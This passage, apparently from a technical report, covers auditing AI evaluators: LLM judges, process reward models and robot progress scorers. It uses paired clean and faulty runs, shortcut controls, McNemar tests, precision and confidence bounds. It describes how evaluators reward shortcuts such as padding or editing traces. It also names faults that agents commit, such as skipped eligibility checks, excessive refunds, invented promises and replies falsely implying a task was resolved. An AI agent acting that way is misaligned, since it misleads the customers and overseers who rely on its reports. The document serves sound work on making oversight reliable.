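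VLAC-Cut may still be useful for its original purpose. In four laboratory tasks, training on the parts it selected plus a fixed number of human corrections raised the success rate 1.5 to 3 times as much as training on the corrections alone. Some of that benefit could come from having more training data rather than from cutting it well.

### Paired solutions for written reasoning

A reward model for text can also learn from counterfactual pairs. Take the solution in which a customer buys notebooks and pens. One edited copy says that two pens at $1 each cost $3 but keeps the correct answer of $6. Another is correct throughout and merely repeats the cost of the notebooks. In a common form of preference training, the model gives solutions x and y scores r(x) and r(y), and the probability that x is better is

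P(x better than y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

If x is the original, training should push this probability towards 1 for the copy with the wrong step and towards 0.5 for the copy with the repeated line. Both kinds of pair are necessary because, if every edited copy were worse, the model could learn to recognise signs of editing instead of bad reasoning.

RoboReward's results suggest a way to test such training. A developer could train the evaluator on examples with changed numbers, then test it on examples with missing steps or mistakes people actually made. If it improves only on changed numbers, it has learned to detect that edit.

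Removing one cue can also leave another in place. Filtering the training labels with an LLM judge seems to have weakened Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's reliance on the final answer, but padding raised the scores of a Qwen2.5-Math-PRM model more often than those of any other model tested.

### Rubrics, checklists and more evidence

Developers can also change the judge's instructions instead of the model itself. A rubric can tell the judge to work through the steps before giving a score, but this cannot make up for steps the judge never sees, as Mohammadi's support desk showed.

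An evaluator can also misjudge progress when it has the steps in view. Two robot evaluators work this way: ProcVLM lists the remaining actions before it scores a run, and SOLE-R1 writes out its reasoning. Liang and colleagues found that ProcVLM wrongly reported a fall in progress at 34% of the moments when the task advanced, and SOLE-R1 at 31%, compared with 25% for the median specialised evaluator. The models differ in other ways, so the reasoning may not have caused the extra errors. A list of steps can also be wrong, and the score may then rise smoothly as the robot follows the wrong procedure.

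A checklist divides the task into smaller questions, so it works only if the evaluator gives credit for a finished part when asked about that part alone. Liang and colleagues tested this at 322 moments when a robot had finished one part of a task but not the whole. General models that scored a sequence of frames gave more credit when asked about the finished part than when asked about the whole task in 68% to 90% of cases. VLAC-Cut did so in only 39%, and the four Robo-Dopamine models in 29% to 38%. A developer planning to use a checklist should first test the evaluator on single items.

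Robometer has worked with a checklist in practice. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used a general model to split a task into two stages and Robometer to judge when the robot could move on to the second. Training raised success from 20% to 70% with Robometer, but success stayed at 20% with RoboReward in the same role. Robometer was therefore the better judge of the stages, but the experiment doesn't show how much the checklist helped because there is no matching result without the stages.

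Showing an evaluator several camera views together can improve its judgments more than asking about each view separately. On 205 clips filmed by three cameras, GPT-6.1 Sol compared frames one second apart and judged whether the task had advanced. Its macro-F1 was 0.635 with the main camera alone, 0.679 with a majority vote over separate requests for each camera, and 0.727 with all three views in one request. When models scored whole sequences instead, the majority vote beat the single request for all four models compared.

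For software agents, the equivalent of another camera is access to the tool log, the database and the company's policy. This access can also save money. In Kumar and colleagues' tests on factual claims, a cheap judge with the source text outperformed an expensive one without it. But a judge with access can still be wrong. In Im's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol had the policy and still rejected most correct runs. A judge can also find the right evidence and then defer to a false note from an expert.

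### Real failures or separate checks?

The main argument for training on real failures is that artificial ones teach a model to recognize the edit that produced them. Rewound videos contain reversed movement and shortened videos stop abruptly, but a video of a robot putting an item in the wrong basket has neither feature. Large collections of real failures now exist, including RoboMIND, which has about 5,000 labelled by cause.

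Failure data also seems to help most when a model has already learned to compare runs. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained the general model underlying Robometer on RoboFAC, a set of about 11,000 simulated and real runs with failures and corrections, and it reached a τ of only 0.10. Training Robometer itself on the same data raised its τ from 0.44 to 0.80.

But collecting more failures will not automatically supply the important ones. In RRM-Bench-1K, 92% of the falls in progress came at the end of a failed attempt or after a drop or a bad release, and only 3% followed a placement in the wrong location. A model trained on such data could learn to recognise drops very well but barely learn to check destinations. Developers would have to seek out the rare failures, and even then a new policy might fail in ways the old one never did.

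Separate checks deal with rare failures more directly, because a rule about the destination works even if nobody has recorded a violation. For the kettle refund, one program can check that $40 reached the customer's account, and another can check that the agent confirmed eligibility before paying. Neither result can make up for the other, whereas in a single score a successful payment might hide a skipped check. For robots, Liang and colleagues describe Thea, a system that compares the camera image with a stated condition and returns success, failure or still in progress, along with its evidence.

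Each check also adds its own false alarms. If two independent checks each reject 5% of good runs, requiring a run to pass both rejects almost 10%. Somebody must also write the rules, and whatever they leave out goes unchecked, like the extra open drawer that the re-rendered reward hid. Even a written rule about a basket can't be applied if the camera can't see the basket.

Explicit checks are better for requirements that people can state and check against the record, such as the right account, the right object or a compulsory step. Learned judgment is still necessary for events that are hard to capture in rules, such as a slipping grip or a misleading reply, and real failures are the most relevant training data for those. Liang and colleagues suggest measuring improvements in training and in checks separately. With better training, the evaluator should detect more setbacks of each kind without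 raising more false alarms while the task advances. With better checks, it should give fewer failed runs a success-level score without worsening the ranking of finished runs.

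## How can an evaluator be audited step by step?

A team can test an evaluator it already uses without retraining it or inspecting its internals. The procedure below works for an LLM judge that flags faulty runs and, with small changes, for a reward model that returns a score.

1. Write down which steps the task requires, which other routes are acceptable and what counts as a good result.
2. List everything the evaluator receives, and record its instruction, model version and software.
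3. Run shortcut controls on the same test: one predictor that sees only the final state, one that sees only elapsed time and one that sees nothing of the run.
4. Build pairs of runs that end in the same state, where one run follows the required process and the other doesn't.
5. Build pairs with the same process and different final states.
6. Make harmless edits to correct runs.
7. Score the runs in pairs, and have the evaluator judge some runs more than once.
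8. Repeat the test on failures that real agents or robots produced.

If the team plans to use the score to train a policy, it should also compare the mean scores of different outcomes before training, as in the drawer experiments.

### What the process requires and what the evaluator receives

The written requirements determine which runs are clean. If a run labelled clean contains a fault, the audit will count a correct flag as a false alarm. Ghafouri therefore accepted a run as a clean parent only if it passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter program that checked details such as the patient's identity, the dose and the required laboratory tests. The grader alone rejected more than half of the 1,260 runs by her two agents. Scripts produced 56 of the 193 clean parents, including 32 of the 34 with medication orders. Her results on wrong doses therefore come mostly from scripted runs,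 which are probably tidier than a real agent's.

Before running the evaluator, the team can compare the inputs it would receive for a faulty run and for its clean parent. If the inputs are identical, there is nothing to test. But a fault can change the input and still be undetectable. Ghafouri gave six judges four amounts of information about the same runs and told them to check each step. The table gives their average paired discrimination.

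| What the judges saw | Final answer unchanged by the fault | Final answer changed by the fault | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Tool calls as well | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Tool responses as well | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The agent's reasoning as well | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

When the judges were given only the task and the answer, they could not detect even the faults that changed the answer, presumably because they had nothing to check the answer against. Adding the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it lowered discrimination on misreported clinical values by 0.18. The audit should therefore give the evaluator the same input it will receive in use.

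### Shortcut controls

Shortcut controls mainly reveal weaknesses in the test. If a predictor that only counts steps does as well as the evaluator, the test can't show that the evaluator uses anything besides length. On robot videos, for instance, a predictor that uses only elapsed time gets a perfect value-order correlation. The no-input control reveals answers that are easy to guess. When Rahman replaced every frame with a blank one, models still answered about half of TempCompass's action questions correctly, compared with 29% for random guessing.

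A control can also expose a careless edit. For example, deleting the eligibility check without replacing it lets a step counter pick out every faulty run. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) lists nine ways to damage a correct run. Dropping a step or stopping halfway makes the run shorter, while calling an invented tool or repeating finished steps makes it longer. A balanced mix of shortening and lengthening edits gives no overall advantage to an evaluator that simply prefers long or short runs.

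If the evaluator works by choosing the better of two runs, the team should show it each pair in both orders. KC tried this with a small Qwen model that compared written answers. In English, the model gave the same verdict in both orders for only 63% of pairs. That figure is rough because the pairs came from just ten original answers.

### Making the pairs

The team makes a pair with the same final state by editing one step of a correct run and replaying the later steps, so that the tools respond to what the edited run does. Edits can still leave traces. In Mohammadi's runs with an excessive refund, the agent's original reply was left unchanged, so it stated the correct amount while the payment record showed a larger one. A real agent on the same support desk stated the amount it had refunded in all 20 of its refund replies. A judge could therefore have flagged the contradiction instead of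 the overpayment.

Mohammadi could partly check this. In 25 of the runs with a skipped eligibility check, the reply and the payment agreed. The judge that saw every step flagged all 25, so it did not need a contradiction between the reply and the payment to detect a skipped check. But all 50 runs in the wrong-amount group contained that contradiction, so they can't show which cue the judge used there.

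To make a pair with the same process, the team keeps the agent's steps and changes something outside the agent's control, such as whether the payment service loses the refund. The loss has to come after the agent's last step. If an error message arrives earlier and the agent still tells the customer the money is on its way, the agent's conduct is faulty too.

Harmless edits should change the record about as much as the faults do. Ghafouri's harmless edits made little difference to the judges, so a reaction to trivial formatting can't explain her results. But some of her faults removed a whole step, so a closer control would add or move a whole step without breaking a rule.

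### An illustrative audit

Suppose a team audits a judge that evaluates how an agent handles kettle refunds. The numbers in this example are invented. The judge sees the full record and the customer's account, and is instructed to decide only whether the agent followed the policy. The team starts with 100 correct runs and makes three edited copies of each.

| Version of the 100 runs | Flagged | Change from clean parents |
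|---|---|---|
| Clean parent | 60 | |
| Harmless extra order look-up | 66 | +0.06 |
| Payment service loses the refund afterwards | 75 | +0.15 |
| Second order look-up replaces the eligibility check | 80 | +0.20 |

The judge's recall on skipped checks is 80%, but it also flags 60% of the clean parents, so its paired discrimination is only 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. A lost payment raises its flag rate almost as much, even though the loss has nothing to do with the agent's conduct. Some of the 0.20 may also come from the repeated look-up, since a harmless repeat raises the flag rate by 0.06.

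To find out whether the 0.20 could be due to chance, the team needs the verdicts for each pair.

| | Clean parent flagged | Clean parent passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faulty run flagged** | 52 | 28 | 80 |
| **Faulty run passed** | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The judge gives both runs the same verdict in 64 pairs. The other 36 are *discordant pairs*. If the edit made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 28 to 8 would happen only about 0.1% of the time. This calculation is the exact McNemar test. In a real example, Mohammadi's reply-only judge split 10 to 2 on invented promises, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time.

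The totals of 80 and 60 are not enough for this test. They could come from a split of 20 to 0, which would happen by chance about twice in a million audits, or from a split of 40 to 20, which would happen a little more than once in a hundred.

A difference that is clearly not due to chance can still be of little practical use. *Precision* is the share of flagged runs that are really faulty:

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f),

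where p is the share of all runs that are faulty, r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate. If 5% of real runs skip the check, then 50 of every 1,000 runs are faulty. The judge flags 40 of those and 570 of the 950 correct runs, so its precision is 40/610, or about 6.6%. Someone who picked runs at random would find a fault in 5% of them.

Even good judges lose precision when faults are rare. Ghafouri estimates that 63% of the strongest judge's flags would be right if 5% of runs were faulty, but only 25% would be right if 1% of runs were faulty.

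For a reward model that returns a score, the team can count the pairs in which the clean parent scores higher and the pairs in which the faulty run scores higher, then apply the same test. The team should treat a pair as a tie if its two scores differ by no more than repeated scores of the same run do.

### How many runs are enough?

Mohammadi's step-checking judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs. That does not mean its false-alarm rate is zero. A judge with a true rate of 3.6% would still get through 100 independent runs without a false alarm 2.5% of the time, because 0.964^100 ≈ 0.025. The 95% confidence interval therefore extends up to 3.6%. More generally, with no false alarms in n runs, its upper end is

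1 − 0.025^(1/n).

If 5% of runs were faulty, all of this judge's flags would be correct if its true false-alarm rate were zero, but only 55% would be correct if the rate were 3.6%, the upper end of the interval. Bringing that upper end below 1% takes about 370 clean runs without a false alarm.

For paired discrimination Δ, an approximate 95% interval is

Δ ± 1.96 × √((d − Δ²) / n),

where n is the number of pairs and d is the share that are discordant. In the invented audit, d is 0.36 and the interval runs from 0.09 to 0.31. With only 25 pairs and the same proportions, it would run from −0.02 to 0.42, and the team could not rule out chance. A team that divides 100 pairs equally among four fault types has only 25 pairs of each.

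Near-copies also add less evidence than the same number of distinct examples. Mohammadi's 50 invented promises, for instance, used only four different sentences. Fifty differently worded promises would have shown much better how a judge handles promises in general.

An audit needs enough test pairs for each rare but serious fault. MedGemma, a medical version of the general model Gemma 3, had a respectable overall paired discrimination of 0.73 in Ghafouri's tests. Yet it passed four of the nine runs with a tenfold overdose, all of which the other five judges flagged. Those four misses justify a larger test, since nine cases are too few to estimate how often MedGemma would miss an overdose.

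### Verdicts that change by themselves

A judge may give different verdicts on the same run. *MAWILE* (2026), a tool for auditing LLM judges, measures this by running the judge repeatedly on items before editing them. Ghafouri's judges agreed with their earlier verdicts 93.4% of the time. Li tested three judges of coding agents and found that the judges agreed with theirs 88% to 92% of the time.

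Random changes go in both directions, so on average they do not create paired discrimination where there is none. However, they add discordant pairs, which makes the estimate less certain.

A change of software is more dangerous because it can shift many verdicts in the same direction. When Mohammadi reran his judges using newer software to run the same model, the step-checking judge repeated 392 of its 400 verdicts, but the reply-only judge repeated 289. The reply-only judge's false alarms on the same 100 clean runs fell from 33 to 23. If a team had judged the faulty runs on the old software and their clean parents on the new, it could have mistaken this shift for about 10 points of detection. A team should judge both halves of every pair in the same session and repeat the audit after a software update.

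### Noticing a fault without judging it correctly

An evaluator can notice a fault and still give the wrong verdict. Ghafouri read 40 explanations that judges gave for passing a run with a misreported clinical value. In nine of them, the judge acknowledged that the value contradicted the patient's record but still called the run safe. More evidence would not have helped there, but a clearer instruction about which errors matter might have helped.

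An evaluator can also flag a faulty run for the wrong reason. The team can check for this by asking the evaluator to name the faulty step and comparing its answer with the step that was edited. Mohammadi's step-checking judge named the right step for all 209 faults it detected at a step the agent had carried out, but it chose the wrong fault type for 74 of the 257 faults it detected in total. Some of those errors are debatable, since looking up the policy for an invented product could count as either an invented argument or a useless tool call.

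If a reward model gives no explanation, the direction in which its score changes is some evidence of whether it judges the process. The score should fall when an edit makes the agent skip a required check and stay about the same after a harmless edit. A large change after both edits shows only that the model is sensitive to editing.

### Do planted faults stand for real ones?

Software engineers use *mutation testing* to answer a similar question about their tests. A tool makes small changes to working code, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and the engineers check whether their tests catch the altered versions, called mutants.

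Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, compared mutants with 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, they took a set of tests that missed it and added a test that caught it. If mutants are a good substitute for real faults, the added test should also catch more mutants, and it did for 73% of the faults. In a separate comparison of automatically generated tests, the sets that caught more mutants tended to catch more real faults, even after the researchers controlled for how much of the code the tests ran.

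The other 27% (95 faults) show the limits of the method. Of these, 32 would have required stronger or new kinds of edit. Just and colleagues found no suitable kind of edit for the remaining 63, most of which came from a wrong algorithm that small changes to correct code will not reproduce.

How the faults are made also matters. Andrews (2005) found that automatically generated mutants resembled real faults, whereas faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones.

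These results give some support to audits with planted faults, but an LLM judge can react to signs of editing because it reads the record, whereas a software test just runs the code. Agents also make mistakes that resemble a wrong algorithm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failures of multi-agent systems and found that faults usually entered early, mostly as decisions or fabrications about the state of the task. An early misunderstanding can affect every later step, which a single edit to a correct run will not imitate well.

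Mohammadi planted six types of fault in equal numbers, but when he ran automatic checks on 60 runs from a real agent, all 13 faulty runs they found were early stops. The checks could not detect two of the six types, so the agent's faults may have been more varied.

Even faults of the same type looked different. The step-checking judge caught 44 of 50 planted early stops but only 6 of the 13 real ones. In the seven it missed, the agent looked up the order and then sent a reply that read like a resolution. The planted version always ended with a promise to get back to the customer, so it never tested this case. (The same small model acted as both agent and judge, which may also have affected the result.)

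Ghafouri found a similar difference. Of 587 unedited runs that the benchmark's grader accepted, her stricter program flagged nine. In all nine, the agent correctly placed no order but never retrieved the laboratory result that would have justified this decision. In the runs where she planted a skipped laboratory check, the agent always placed an order.

Planted faults are therefore useful for finding which kinds of fault an evaluator misses and for comparing evaluators on the same faults, but they are a poor guide to what share of real faults an evaluator will catch.

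### Testing on natural failures

Estimating that share requires people to label real runs. The simplest method is to label a random sample, but if only 5% of runs are faulty, 100 labels will yield about five faulty runs. Labelling more of the runs that the evaluator flagged finds faults faster, but the team then has to correct the estimate for the uneven sampling.

Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 runs (these numbers are also invented). People label 50 of the flagged runs and find 20 faults, then label 90 of the 900 passed runs and find 3. Each labeled flagged run gets a weight of two, and each labeled passed run gets a weight of ten. The judge therefore caught an estimated 40 faults and missed 30, for a recall of 57%. Without these weights, recall would seem to be 20/23, or 87%. The weighted estimate is still uncertain, because finding three faults in 90 passed runs is compatible with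 about 6 to 85 missed faults in all 900.

*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) uses this kind of sampling to audit clinical AI systems. Three people with clinical backgrounds score each decision in a sampled run, using only the evidence available at that point. This helps keep the final outcome from influencing their labels.

The team should repeat this part of the audit for each new agent. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates cannot in general be carried over from one agent to another. Li used error rates measured on one coding agent to correct three judges' scores for its successor. The correction raised the average error in the estimated difference between the two agents from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made the estimate worse in 59 of 60 comparisons. Rescoring a fixed set of old runs can reveal a change in the judge, but not how well it handles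 a new agent's mistakes.

### What each result establishes

For the shortcut controls, a pass means that the controls score much worse than the evaluator.

| Test | What a pass establishes | What a failure establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut controls | These shortcuts alone can't explain the evaluator's score. Other shortcuts still might. | The test rewards a shortcut. The evaluator may or may not use it. |
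| Same final state, different process | The evaluator responds to something other than the final state. It may be reacting to a trace of the edit. | The evaluator doesn't distinguish these faults from correct runs. It may not have received the evidence, or may not have used it. |
| Same process, different final state, with a question about conduct | The result didn't sway these verdicts. An evaluator that flags every run also passes. | The result affects the verdict on conduct. An unclear instruction could be the cause. |
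| Harmless edits | The evaluator tolerates these edits. It may still reject other valid routes. | The evaluator penalises some acceptable differences. It may still detect real faults as well. |
| Repeated verdicts | The evaluator is stable with this software. Its verdicts may be consistently wrong. | A single verdict is unreliable. The average over many pairs may still be informative. |
| Natural failures | The evaluator catches the kinds of fault in the sample from this agent. A new agent may fail differently. | The evaluator misses real faults or flags correct runs, unless the human labels are wrong. |
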